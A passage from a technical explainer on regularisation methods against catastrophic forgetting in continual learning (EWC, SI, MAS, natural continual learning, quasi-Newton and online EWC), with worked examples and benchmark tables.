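| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| √v from Adam | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Average absolute gradient | 97.4% | 73.4% |
| Square root of the Fisher diagonal | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher diagonal (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias-only variant ignores how much each parameter reduced the loss, yet it protects at least as well as SI. Removing the bias makes SI worse on both benchmarks. Benzing concludes that SI owes its performance to the bias, not the path integral. This goes a little too far. The path integral evidently contains useful information too, because the unbiased variant still reaches 96.3% on permuted MNIST, where an equal penalty on every parameter reached only 88%.

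A test with larger batches supports the explanation. Larger batches have less gradient noise, so SI should be less closely related to the Fisher. With 2,048 examples per batch instead of 256, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and 70.0% on Split CIFAR. An importance measure computed from the squared difference between two batches' gradients, which keeps only the noise, scored 97.1% and 74.4%.

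Across parameters, the correlation between SI's importance and √v was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. It was lower on the later CIFAR tasks, where the strong penalty also moves the parameters. In two control runs with a weaker penalty or none, it was again close to 1.

But high correlations can depend on a few very important parameters. On the first CIFAR task, before the division by Δ_i² + ξ, even the unbiased variant correlated strongly with √v. Its correlation dropped to 0.5 when Benzing removed the 5% of parameters with the largest unbiased importances. After the same procedure, the correlations for SI and the bias-only variant were 0.9.

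### Why MAS also resembles a square root

For MAS, Benzing takes the network's probabilities as its output. If the network is confident, the most likely label dominates the sum of their squares, and MAS is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability, with labels drawn from the model. The Fisher entry is the average square of the same gradient. For gradients normally distributed around zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square. If this factor is the same for every parameter, MAS is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher diagonal.

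The measured correlation between the two was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on every CIFAR task. The published MAS code appears to use raw scores instead of probabilities. That version performed about the same, at 97.2% and 73.9%, but adding a constant to every raw score changes the importances even though the predictions stay the same.

The factor of 0.8 depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of size 1 on every example, and another has a gradient of size 10 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest. Both have a Fisher entry of 1, but their average absolute gradients are 1 and 0.1. MAS therefore tends to give less protection to parameters that matter only for rare inputs. *Affect and Effect* describes not squaring as an advantage on noisy brain recordings, because squaring amplifies noise, but warns that unusual inputs, such as muscle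 spikes in the signal, can still inflate the importances.

### Does the exact scale matter?

The table shows no loss of accuracy from replacing the Fisher diagonal with its square root. The square root scores 0.4 points higher on Split CIFAR, but this difference is within the noise. Taking the square root keeps the order of the parameters but compresses the differences in their importance, so a parameter 10,000 times as important as another becomes only 100 times as important. If the penalty worked by accurately forecasting the rise in the old loss, this compression should have reduced accuracy.

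In an exact quadratic, the scale does matter. In the two-parameter example from the second section, the importances are 100 and 1, and task B depends only on the sum of the parameters. With the correct importances, training on B raised A's loss by 0.41 and left B with a loss of 0.004. If we use the square roots, 10 and 1, and adjust λ so that A's loss rises by the same 0.41, B is left with a loss of 0.044. With an equal penalty on both parameters, B's loss is 0.34. The roots give much of the benefit, but B's loss is about ten times as large as with the correct importances.

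The square root also makes the penalty depend on the arbitrary choice of units. If we measure a parameter in units a tenth as large, its change δ_i becomes ten times larger and its Fisher entry F_i becomes a hundred times smaller, so F_iδ_i² stays the same. With √F_i in place of F_i, the penalty becomes ten times larger even though the network is identical.

Taking the root may do little harm in deep networks because the diagonal is already a rough forecast, so compressing its values loses little accurate information and may limit the damage from the largest errors. Some methods change the scale on purpose. For example, the version of EWC in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) caps the importances.

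Benzing gives a theoretical reason for the square root, based on uncertainty about where task A's optimum lies. Adding this uncertainty to the Laplace approximation makes importance proportional to the curvature when the curvature is small, and to its square root when the curvature is large. But Benzing notes that the networks in these experiments are not quite in the range where the square root applies.

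The equal penalty's 88% shows that differences between parameters are important, as does a test in which Benzing based the importances on the size of the weights and got less than 95%. These results do not establish that only the ranking of the parameters matters, because the square root is one fairly mild change of scale, tested on two benchmarks where the good methods score almost alike. More extreme changes could do worse.

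Taking the square root can also change the ranking of parameters when importances are added across several tasks. A parameter with importances of 100 and 0 on two tasks ranks above one with 36 on both, because the sums are 100 and 72. If we take the roots before adding, the sums are 10 and 12, and the order reverses. The root also changes the overall scale of the importances. The best penalty strength on permuted MNIST was 1,000 for the Fisher diagonal and 2 for its root, and on Split CIFAR it was 50,000 and 10. The results therefore support some freedom in how importances are spaced, provided that the penalty strength is tuned again.

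## How the penalty relates to Newton's method

Newton's method uses second derivatives to minimise a function in fewer steps. Both it and a curvature-weighted penalty start from the second-order expansion of a loss, and in a quadratic problem both lead to division by a Hessian, so they are easy to confuse. However, they use the curvature of different losses, and for different purposes.

### The Newton step

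Newton's method replaces the loss around the current parameters θ with its second-order expansion and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. In matrix notation, with the gradient g and the Hessian H both taken at θ, the quadratic is

m(δ) = L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At its minimum the slope is zero in every parameter, so g + Hδ = 0 and

δ = −H⁻¹g

For a single parameter, the Newton step is −g/h, where g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature. A slope of 10 and a curvature of 2 give a move of −5. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one step reaches the minimum from any starting point. Otherwise the method recomputes the gradient and Hessian and steps again. The curvature has to be positive, because with a slope of 10 and a curvature of −2 the formula moves the parameter by +5, which is uphill.

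Newton's method is faster than gradient descent because it treats steep and shallow directions differently. In the bowl from the first section, with curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradient at (1, 1) is (100, 1). Newton's method divides each slope by its curvature and reaches the minimum in one step. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both parameters, which must be below 0.02 for the steep parameter to converge. The shallow parameter then needs more than a hundred steps to get within a tenth of its original distance from the minimum.

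### Both tasks at the old solution

Suppose training on task A has converged, so that A's gradient is zero at θ_A. Expand B's loss around the same point, and add a penalty that uses A's full Hessian instead of just its diagonal. Apart from a constant, the objective is

g_Bᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_Bδ + (λ/2) δᵀH_Aδ

Setting its slope to zero gives

δ = −(H_B + λH_A)⁻¹ g_B

A Newton step on the joint loss, L_A + L_B, from the same point uses the gradient g_B, because L_A has zero gradient there, and the Hessian H_A + H_B. The step is −(H_A + H_B)⁻¹g_B, which is the penalised solution with λ = 1. A Newton step on L_B alone is −H_B⁻¹g_B. The two steps differ only in the H_A term, so H_A provides all the protection for task A.

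In one dimension, let A have a curvature of 4 and its minimum at 0, and let B have a curvature of 1 and its minimum at 5:

L_A = 2θ², L_B = ½(θ − 5)²

At θ_A = 0, B's slope is −5. The joint Newton step is 5/(4 + 1) = 1, and θ = 1 is exactly where the sum of the two losses is lowest. Newton's method on B alone moves by 5/1 and ends at 5. Other values of λ give other compromises:

| λ | Final θ | A's loss | B's loss | Sum |
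|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B alone) | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

In a deep network, a penalty that uses the full Hessian matches Newton's method on the joint loss only for the first step. A second Newton step would need A's gradient and Hessian at the new point, which require A's data to compute. The penalty keeps using the Hessian from θ_A. EWC also drops the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, so its solution differs even from the first joint Newton step.

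### Linear regression, where the match is exact

For linear regression with squared error, the match holds throughout training. The loss on A is ½ Σ_n (x_nᵀθ − y_n)², and its Hessian is Σ_n x_n x_nᵀ, which depends on neither θ nor the labels. Because the Hessian is constant in θ, all higher derivatives are zero and the second-order expansion around θ_A equals A's loss exactly. Adding the full quadratic penalty to B's loss gives the joint loss minus a constant, so the two objectives have the same minimizers.

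*Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) states this as a formal result for every model linear in its parameters, but acknowledges that experts may find it obvious. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that includes weight decay and covers any number of earlier tasks.

The result holds even if A has too little data to determine the parameters. Suppose A has one example, with inputs (1, 1) and a correct answer of 2. Any θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fits it. Suppose training on A stopped at (1, 1), and task B's only example has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 3. Joint training gives (3, −1), which fits both examples. Every entry of A's Hessian is 1, so the full penalty is ½(δ₁ + δ₂)², which is zero as long as θ₁ + θ₂ stays the same. Training on B with this penalty also gives (3, −1). With only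 the diagonal, the penalty is ½(δ₁² + δ₂²), and training ends at (2, 1), which fits neither example.

Heckel points out that using the exact Hessian takes a lot of memory. For a linear model, the Hessian equals JᵀJ, where each row of J is the gradient of the output for one training example. In a model with more parameters than examples, storing J takes more space than storing the training data, so it would be simpler to keep the data. Heckel instead uses a sketch, which multiplies J by a random matrix to compress it into fewer rows.

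Heckel tested this on a model with 4,704 fixed random features and trainable output weights, so that the theory applied. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, a sketch of 400 rows per task performed nearly as well as joint training on all the data. On Split MNIST with a single output layer, 100 rows were enough, while EWC failed completely. The gap to joint training grew with each task as sketching errors accumulated.

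Matching joint training is a sensible goal only if joint training gives good estimates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, studied this for linear tasks that share true weights but have noisy labels and different inputs. They proved that a penalty with a well-chosen matrix estimates the true weights with an error of the same order as joint training. An equal penalty on every parameter can do arbitrarily worse, even at its best strength. In their two-parameter example, the first task's inputs carry a lot of information about the first parameter and almost none about the second, and the reverse is true for the second task. The learner should then penalize changes to the first parameter heavily and changes to the second lightly, which it cannot do with one common strength.

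For logistic regression, a quadratic penalty only approximates the old loss, because the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities and so changes with θ. *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning* (2024) uses this approximation with the full Hessian, computed by automatic differentiation after each task. Jung and colleagues keep a small set of artificial input vectors chosen to reproduce the old Hessian, and penalise changes in the model's predictions on them. On a version of ImageNet split into tasks, a memory equivalent to 2% of the data gave 74% accuracy, against 77.6% for joint training. With a memory of 0.3%, accuracy was 60%, twice that of replaying stored examples.

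### Speed and protection

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss it is minimising, to reach the minimum sooner. The penalty uses the curvature of task A's loss, which the learner can no longer measure, to limit how much that loss increases during training on task B. A parameter with high curvature moves little in both cases. In Newton's method this is because a short step is enough to remove the slope, while under the penalty it is because a long step would increase task A's loss, even if it would reduce task B's.

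In a convex problem, an error in the curvature also slows Newton's method but makes training with the penalty converge to the wrong place. Suppose we use a curvature of 8 instead of the correct 4 for task A in the one-dimensional example. Newton's method on the joint loss would divide by 9 instead of 5, so its first step would stop at 0.56. Later steps would still take it to 1, because the joint gradient is zero only there. The penalized loss, however, would have its minimum at 0.56, so further training could not correct the error.

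EWC uses curvature to measure each parameter's importance, but it is not a second-order optimiser. Researchers usually minimise its objective with gradient descent or Adam, neither of which divides the gradient by a Hessian.

If training stops early, the choice of step can still partly replace a penalty. In the example, one gradient step on B alone with a learning rate of 0.2 goes from 0 to the joint minimum at 1, because 0.2 is 1/(4 + 1), the inverse of the joint curvature. After ten steps, θ has reached 4.46 and most of the protection is gone. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that for linear regression, stopping gradient descent early is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty, provided that the learning rate can be a matrix, which allows different speeds in different directions. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*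 (2026) also studies a fixed budget of gradient steps per task alongside an explicit penalty.

### How large a learning rate the penalty allows

A strong penalty can make gradient descent unstable. Take one parameter, and let h be the curvature of B's loss in it. The penalised objective then has a curvature of λF_i + h. If e is the parameter's distance from the minimum of this objective, the slope is (λF_i + h)e, and one step with learning rate η changes the distance to

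e ← (1 − η(λF_i + h)) e

The distance shrinks only if the factor in front of e lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η(λF_i + h) < 2

Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from.

In the one-dimensional example, training on B alone is stable up to a learning rate of 2. With the penalty at λ = 1, the limit falls to 0.4, and at λ = 10 it falls to 0.049. A learning rate of 0.05 is slightly too high for λ = 10. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.05, so a parameter that starts 0.12 away is 16 away after a hundred steps. A penalty too strong for the learning rate would therefore ruin performance on task A.

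When parameters interact in B's loss, the largest curvature in any direction sets the limit. This curvature is at least as large as the largest λF_i + h for a single parameter, so the condition above is necessary but may not be enough.

The most important parameter therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. If one parameter has λF_i = 10,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. Another parameter, with no importance and a curvature of 1 in B's loss, then moves only a third of the way to its best value in 2,000 steps. This parameter has no penalty, so it needs only more steps, or an optimiser that scales each parameter separately. Its slow progress can still make the penalty seem too strong for the network to learn B.

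In published settings, a larger λ has been paired with a smaller learning rate. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, searched for the best EWC settings on several benchmarks. They chose a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 10 on permuted MNIST, and a learning rate of 0.0005 with λ = 400 on Split MNIST. Under plain gradient descent, the first pair is stable only if no importance exceeds 20, and the second only if none exceeds 10. Two benchmarks are too few to show that these settings were chosen because of stability.

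Capping the importances raises the limit. Another solution is to evaluate the penalty's pull at the end of the step instead of at the start. Solving for the new displacement gives

δ_i ← (δ_i − η g_B,i) / (1 + ηλF_i)

A large importance now shrinks the displacement towards zero and cannot make it overshoot, so only B's own curvature limits the learning rate.

### Optimisers that scale each parameter separately

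Diagonal Newton ignores the interactions and divides each slope by its own second derivative. For the EWC objective, the step at θ_A is

δ_i = −g_B,i / (h_i + λF_i)

where h_i is B's second derivative in parameter i. Each parameter gets a learning rate suited to its own curvature, so one very important parameter no longer slows down the rest.

The diagonal approximation is poor when parameters interact strongly. In the tilted bowl from the first section, whose Hessian has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it, a full Newton step from (1, 0) reaches the minimum. A diagonal Newton step goes to (0, −0.98) and lowers the loss only from 25.3 to 24.3. With three parameters that interact equally strongly, diagonal Newton would diverge unless it took smaller steps.

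Adam's divisor, √v, is closer to the square root of the curvature than to the curvature itself, because v resembles a Fisher diagonal. Adam's steps are also rarely much larger than the learning rate, however large the gradient. This property is more useful here because a parameter with a very large penalty then tends to jitter around its old value instead of diverging.

This helps explain the huge values of λ in some papers. The appendix to *Natural continual learning* reports a best λ of 100 million for EWC on Split MNIST with separate output layers, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Plain gradient descent with the same λ and learning rate would be stable only if every importance were below about 0.00002.

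The natural gradient replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix of the task in training. It looks for the step that most reduces the loss for a given KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is ½ δᵀFδ to second order. Minimising gᵀδ with this quantity held fixed gives g + μFδ = 0 for some constant μ, and so

δ = −η F⁻¹g

For the usual losses, F equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, so this is a Newton step that omits the Hessian's remainder term and has an adjustable length.

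The natural gradient on B does not protect the old task, A, because it limits changes in the predictions on B's inputs but not on A's. Garg and colleagues included it as a baseline, and it performed poorly on most of their benchmarks.

### Natural Continual Learning

Using the old task's curvature to scale the steps does offer protection. Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, combine this idea with the quadratic penalty. Let Λ be the precision matrix of the Gaussian that summarises the old tasks, which is the sum of their Fisher matrices plus the original prior. The gradient of the penalised objective is g_B + Λ(θ − θ_A). Kao and colleagues look for the step that most reduces this objective while keeping ½ δᵀΛδ, the size of the step as measured by the old curvature, within a fixed limit. The same calculation as for the natural gradient multiplies the gradient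 by Λ⁻¹:

θ ← θ − γ [Λ⁻¹g_B + (θ − θ_A)]

Here γ is the learning rate. The first term reduces the loss on task B, mostly by moving the parameters along directions in which the old loss is flat. The second term pulls every parameter back towards its old value at the same rate, because Λ⁻¹ cancels the importances in that term.

The update is zero exactly where the gradient of the penalised objective is zero. In the one-dimensional example, the bracket is (θ − 5)/4 + θ, which is zero at 1, the joint minimum. Without the second term, it would be zero only at 5. Some earlier methods leave that term out, including orthogonal weight modification (OWM), which multiplies B's gradient by a matrix that suppresses the directions used by old inputs. Kao and colleagues show that this matrix approximates Λ⁻¹, and warn that such methods can still forget if training runs long enough.

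Scaling by Λ⁻¹ also reverses which parameters can make training unstable. For a single parameter with old precision Λ_i, the stability condition becomes γ(1 + h/Λ_i) < 2, so higher importance makes training more stable. Parameters with almost no importance can now cause instability, because h/Λ_i is huge. The prior prevents this by adding a constant to every precision, but the constant needs a sensible value.

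The update and the ordinary penalty have the same stationary points, but Kao and colleagues give two reasons why the path still matters, using a two-parameter problem in which the curvature of task A's loss is exact. When both tasks' losses are quadratic, gradient descent on the joint loss reaches the right answer, but task A's loss rises sharply along the way before falling again. When task B's loss has an extra dip, gradient descent can get stuck in a minimum where it has forgotten task A. Natural Continual Learning (NCL) follows the flat direction of task A's loss and finds a different minimum that preserves performance on task A.

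They then compared methods on two image benchmarks. The appendix gives these average accuracies after the last task:

| Method | Split MNIST, separate layers | Split MNIST, shared labels | Split MNIST, single layer | Split CIFAR-100, separate layers | Split CIFAR-100, shared labels | Split CIFAR-100, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.6% | 59.5% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
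| EWC | 98.7% | 63.4% | 20.1% | 75.4% | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Kronecker-factored penalty | 99.0% | 67.9% | 20.0% | 76.6% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| OWM | 99.4% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 28.5% | 29.2% |
| NCL | 99.6% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 78.4% | 38.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

With shared labels, every task uses the same outputs, and the network does not learn which task an image comes from.

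The comparison between NCL and the Kronecker-factored penalty is the most useful because both use the same kind of objective and curvature approximation. They differ mainly in the optimiser, as the ordinary penalty used Adam. The gap is small with separate layers but very large in the harder settings, which suggests that some failures of quadratic penalties come from how they are trained. Tuning the prior accounts for part of the gap. With a standard, untuned prior, NCL scored 84.9% on Split MNIST with shared labels and 47.5% with a single layer, still well ahead of the ordinary penalty.

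Kao and colleagues also suggest why penalties work best with a λ far above its theoretical value of 1. When λ is large, the penalty dominates the gradients that Adam averages, so Adam's scaling starts to resemble the old precision. They tested this on a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, with six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. At λ = 1, the Kronecker-factored penalty failed to prevent catastrophic forgetting. It succeeded when they used a large λ to compute Adam's scaling but kept λ = 1 in the gradient itself. Using the large λ only in the gradient helped less.

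A large λ can therefore compensate for an optimiser that ignores the old curvature, so it does not necessarily mean that the old data deserve more weight than Bayes' rule gives them. This evidence comes from one network and one set of tasks, and a large λ could have other causes, such as a program computing the importances in a way that makes them too small.

### Fisher-orthogonal projection

Garg and colleagues developed a related optimiser in 2026. It has no penalty. It stores 80 gradients from each old task and tries to remove from each new update the part that would interfere with them. If G is the matrix of stored gradients, and F_old and F_new are the Fisher matrices of the old and new tasks, the update is proportional to

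−F_new⁻¹ P g, with P = I − F_old G (Gᵀ F_old F_new⁻¹ F_old G)⁻¹ Gᵀ F_old

A final scaling fixes the update's length, as measured by F_new. In practice, Garg and colleagues use only the diagonals of both Fisher matrices, so applying the inverse of F_new means dividing by its diagonal entries.

P is not quite the projection its name implies. The update should be orthogonal to the stored gradients in the metric defined by F_old, so Gᵀ F_old times the update should be zero. In a network with one parameter and one stored gradient, there is only one direction, so a correct projection would block all movement. But P equals 1 − F_new, so when F_new is 0.01, P is 0.99 and leaves the update almost unchanged. Multiplying the last part of P by F_new⁻¹ would fix this. The error seems to come from the derivation, which compares the raw gradient with a correction already divided by F_new.

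Even so, the method beat EWC on Split MNIST with a single output layer and on Split CIFAR-10, and did about as well on rotated MNIST. It performed poorly on permuted MNIST, possibly because the tasks have so little in common. Training took 40% to 80% longer than with EWC. Removing the projection made the results much worse on most benchmarks.

The comparison may be unfair to EWC because Garg and colleagues tried only four values of λ, from 10 to 400. The largest worked best on Split MNIST, so a higher value might have done better. They also report that their method is much less sensitive to its settings than EWC is to its own, which would be a practical advantage even if a well-tuned EWC scored as well.

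### Quasi-Newton estimates of the old Hessian

Quasi-Newton methods avoid computing the Hessian by learning about it from changes in the gradient. If the parameters move by s and the gradient changes by y, a quadratic loss must satisfy y = Hs. The methods start from a rough estimate B and correct it to agree with the observed pairs of s and y. A simple correction, called SR1 for "symmetric rank one", is

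B ← B + r rᵀ / (sᵀr), with r = y − Bs

The new B gives exactly y when it multiplies s.

For the tilted bowl, the initial estimate of the Hessian is the diagonal alone, 50.5 for each parameter. Moving along s = (1, 1) changes the gradient by (100, 100), but the diagonal gives (50.5, 50.5). The correction raises the diagonal entries to 75.25 and sets the off-diagonal entries to 24.75. The curvature is then right in the steep direction but still fifty times too high in the shallow one. A second step and gradient change, with s = (1, −1), recovers the true Hessian.

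*Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* (Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme, 2025) uses such corrections to improve the EWC penalty. Its method, CSQN, starts from EWC's Fisher diagonal at the end of a task. It samples 10 or 20 random displacements around θ_A, which move unimportant parameters the most, and multiplies each by the Hessian to get y. It then builds a corrected matrix that replaces the diagonal in the penalty. CSQN uses quasi-Newton formulas only to estimate H_A, and the network is still trained with Adam.

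To save memory and keep the penalty from going negative, the SR1 version discards negative corrections. In the tilted bowl, this would discard the second correction, which lowers the curvature in the shallow direction. CSQN can therefore add protection to the EWC penalty but cannot remove any, except through a lower λ. This is consistent with the values that Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme selected. On three of the four benchmarks, the best λ for CSQN with 20 samples was between a hundredth and a thousandth of the best λ for EWC.

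The accuracies are averages over all tasks at the end of training, for five runs:

| Benchmark | No protection | EWC | Kronecker-factored penalty | CSQN (SR1, 20 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 20 tasks | 58.7% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 in ten tasks | 50.5% | 61.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes in ten tasks | 23.9% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
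| Five different image datasets | 33.0% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

CSQN beat EWC on all four benchmarks, though by less than a point on Tiny ImageNet. It also reduced forgetting, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, from 17.1 to 7.5 percentage points on rotated MNIST and from 9.7 to 4.8 on the five datasets. The Kronecker-factored penalty did much better than CSQN on rotated MNIST, where the network was small and fully connected, but worse on the other three benchmarks.

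Part of CSQN's advantage may come from tuning. Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme tried five values of λ for each method. For EWC, the best value was the lowest tried on rotated MNIST and the highest tried on the five datasets, so values outside the range might have done better. But on CIFAR, EWC's best λ was in the middle of the range, and CSQN still gained 5 points.

A single sampled displacement already raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.6% on CIFAR and from 70.6% to 75.3% on the five datasets. One displacement can correct the curvature in only one direction, and there are as many directions as parameters, so the matrix as a whole must still have been a poor estimate of the Hessian.

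With 20 samples, the SR1 version stores 21 numbers per parameter for each task, while the Kronecker-factored penalty needs the equivalent of about eight for the larger image network. To save memory, Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme tried keeping the corrected matrix only for the latest task and using the plain Fisher diagonal for older ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 4 points on three benchmarks but rose to 47.9% on Tiny ImageNet, the best result of any method they tested on that benchmark.

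## Adding up importances over many tasks

With two tasks, there is one old solution to stay near and one set of importances. From the third task on, we have to choose how to combine the importances from earlier tasks and where to center the penalty. Repeating the Bayesian derivation for each new task leads to a different penalty from the one used in the original EWC.

### One penalty at the latest solution

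Huszár applies the Laplace approximation again after every task. Suppose a network has learned A, and then B under a penalty. To learn task C, it needs the log posterior after A and B, but A's data is gone. The best available substitute is the objective it has just minimised:

−log p(θ | D_A, D_B) ≈ L_B(θ) + ½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_prior)(θ_i − θ_A,i)² + constant

Here L_B is summed over examples, and λ_A takes the place of the number of examples in A. Now expand this objective to second order around θ_B. The first-order term is zero because θ_B is its minimum. The penalty is quadratic, so its second derivative is λ_A F_A,i + λ_prior everywhere. B's loss adds about λ_B F_B,i. Training on C then means minimising

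L_C(θ) + ½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i + λ_prior)(θ_i − θ_B,i)²

The curvatures add up, and the anchor moves from θ_A to θ_B. The old anchor is no longer needed because the penalty pulled the parameters towards θ_A during training on B, so θ_B reflects both tasks. Each later task adds its Fisher diagonal to the sum and moves the anchor again.

### Separate anchors and double counting

Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead describe keeping the parameters close to the solutions for both A and B. In their Atari experiments, each new penalty had its anchor at the parameter values of that moment. This form stayed in use, and van de Ven and colleagues still gave EWC one quadratic term per earlier task in 2022. Without a prior, the objective for C is

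L_C(θ) + ½ Σ_i λ_A F_A,i (θ_i − θ_A,i)² + ½ Σ_i λ_B F_B,i (θ_i − θ_B,i)²

Huszár objects that this counts A's data twice, once through the anchor at θ_A and once through θ_B, which the first penalty had already pulled towards θ_A. This double counting systematically favours tasks learned early.

Three tasks with a single parameter show the effect. Let each loss be ½(θ − m)², with m = 0 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C. Every curvature is 1, and so is every λ. Training on A ends at 0, and training on B under the penalty ends at 3, halfway between the two minima. The two rules then lead to different solutions for C:

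| Penalty while training on C | Final θ | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, of strength 2, anchored at 3 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Two, of strength 1, anchored at 0 and 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 37.5 |

With the single penalty, training reaches the joint minimum, 6. With two anchors, it reaches 5, the average of 0, 3 and 12. The 3 is itself the average of A's and B's minima, so A's minimum has a weight of one half in the final answer, B's one sixth and C's one third. A counts three times as much as B, although their losses have the same curvature.

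Huszár also gives a way to keep separate penalties without the bias. The penalty for B needs its centre at the minimum of B's own loss, which the learner can recover from θ_B by subtracting A's pull:

centre for B = [(λ_A F_A + λ_B F_B) θ_B − λ_A F_A θ_A] / (λ_B F_B)

(The printed formula omits λ_B from the denominator.) In the example this is (2 × 3 − 1 × 0)/1 = 6, as it should be. Separate penalties are useful if a task's data becomes available again, because the learner can drop that task's penalty and train on the data as if it were new.

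### The reply, and what experiments can settle

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that Huszár's argument rests on assumptions true of linear regression but not of the tasks they studied, so experiments are needed to find out which penalty is better.

In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter where the learner measured it. In a deep network the curvature varies with the parameters, but the single penalty still applies importances measured at θ_A around θ_B. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) calls this a further approximation, since the old Fisher matrices should be recomputed at each new solution, which is infeasible. Separate anchors at least apply each matrix around the point where it was measured.

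Schwarz and colleagues also expect a moving anchor to make a network remember older tasks less well, and they demonstrate this in an experiment. But double counting older tasks would also produce this difference, because it improves memory of them. In the example, A's loss is 12.5 with two anchors and 18 with one, even though the single anchor gives the better result overall. A fair test therefore has to compare performance on all the tasks together.

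Huszár points out that giving later tasks a larger λ counteracts the bias, so experimenters who tune each λ automatically may never notice it. In the example, setting λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 1.5 removes it completely. Training on B then ends at 4, and training on C with both anchors ends at 6. The double counting departs from Bayes' rule, but that does not determine which version will work better in a deep network with well-tuned penalties.

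### Storage

With separate penalties, you store an old value and an importance for every parameter after each task. For van de Ven's network of 478,410 parameters, that is 3.8 megabytes per task at four bytes per number, or 383 megabytes after a hundred tasks. A single penalty takes 3.8 megabytes regardless of the number of tasks. For a model with a billion parameters, separate penalties would take 800 gigabytes after a hundred tasks, compared with 8 gigabytes for a single penalty.

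The original EWC does not need the extra storage because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted, the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. A program only has to store the sum of the importances and the importance-weighted average of the old solutions. In the example, penalties of strength 1 at 0 and 3 are equivalent, apart from a constant, to one penalty of strength 2 at 1.5. Huszár's penalty has the same strength but is centred on the latest solution, 3. Saving memory does not justify moving the centre there.

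### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues combine the single anchor with a sum that fades. In their method, online EWC, the penalty for task t and the update after it are

½ Σ_i γ F*_(t−1),i (θ_i − θ_(t−1),i)²

F*_t = γ F*_(t−1) + F_t

F_t is the Fisher diagonal for task t alone, F* is the running total, and γ is a number below 1. While the network learns a new task, the previous task's importances have a weight of γ, those of the task before it γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the tenth task back has a weight of 0.35 and the fiftieth 0.005. A low weight makes an old task easier to overwrite but does not itself erase it from the network.

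γ was originally meant to handle tasks that come back. If the network trains on A again, a plain sum includes A's importances twice. Replacing A's earlier contribution would require storing it separately and recognising that A had returned. Online EWC instead removes a fraction of the whole total, so it only has to detect that the task has changed, for example from a shift in the rewards a game-playing agent receives. Fading also lets parameters change more when the network learns new tasks, and reduces the influence of any old task on which training had not converged.

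Implementations of the running sum vary. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) uses γ only in the update, not in the penalty. At γ = 0, its penalty still protects the most recent task, whereas the penalty of Schwarz and colleagues disappears. Another common variant is a moving average, which multiplies the old total by α and adds 1 − α times the new Fisher diagonal. If the total starts at zero, this average is exactly 1 − α times the fading sum with γ = α, so rescaling λ makes the two equivalent.

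Schwarz and colleagues also normalise each task's Fisher diagonal before adding it, as does the 2024 paper, so that the diagonal's overall size doesn't determine how much protection the task gets. The survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes this scale as arbitrary. Schwarz and colleagues argue that more deterministic policies produce larger Fisher values. In the softmax examples earlier, confidence made the values smaller, but normalising helps in either case.

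It is less clear that fading improves accuracy. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* derives online EWC as a limiting case of a method that fits a whole distribution over the parameters, and shows how to include γ in the more general method. Including γ did not improve results in the paper's experiments, but the benchmarks included sequences of only six, eight and ten tasks. With a γ of 0.9, the first of six tasks still has a weight of 0.59 when the last begins, so the experiments are weak evidence about sequences of fifty or a hundred tasks.

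### Why the network stiffens

A Fisher entry is never negative, so a plain sum of importances never decreases. If every task has the same curvature in a parameter, task t moves that parameter only 1/t of the way from its current value to the task's own minimum.

In the one-parameter example, this is correct because the joint minimum is the average of the separate minima, and each new number should change an average less than the one before. In a deep network, though, the sum also keeps importances that are out of date. It continues to protect a parameter that mattered for an earlier task even if the network has since forgotten that task or now solves it using other weights.

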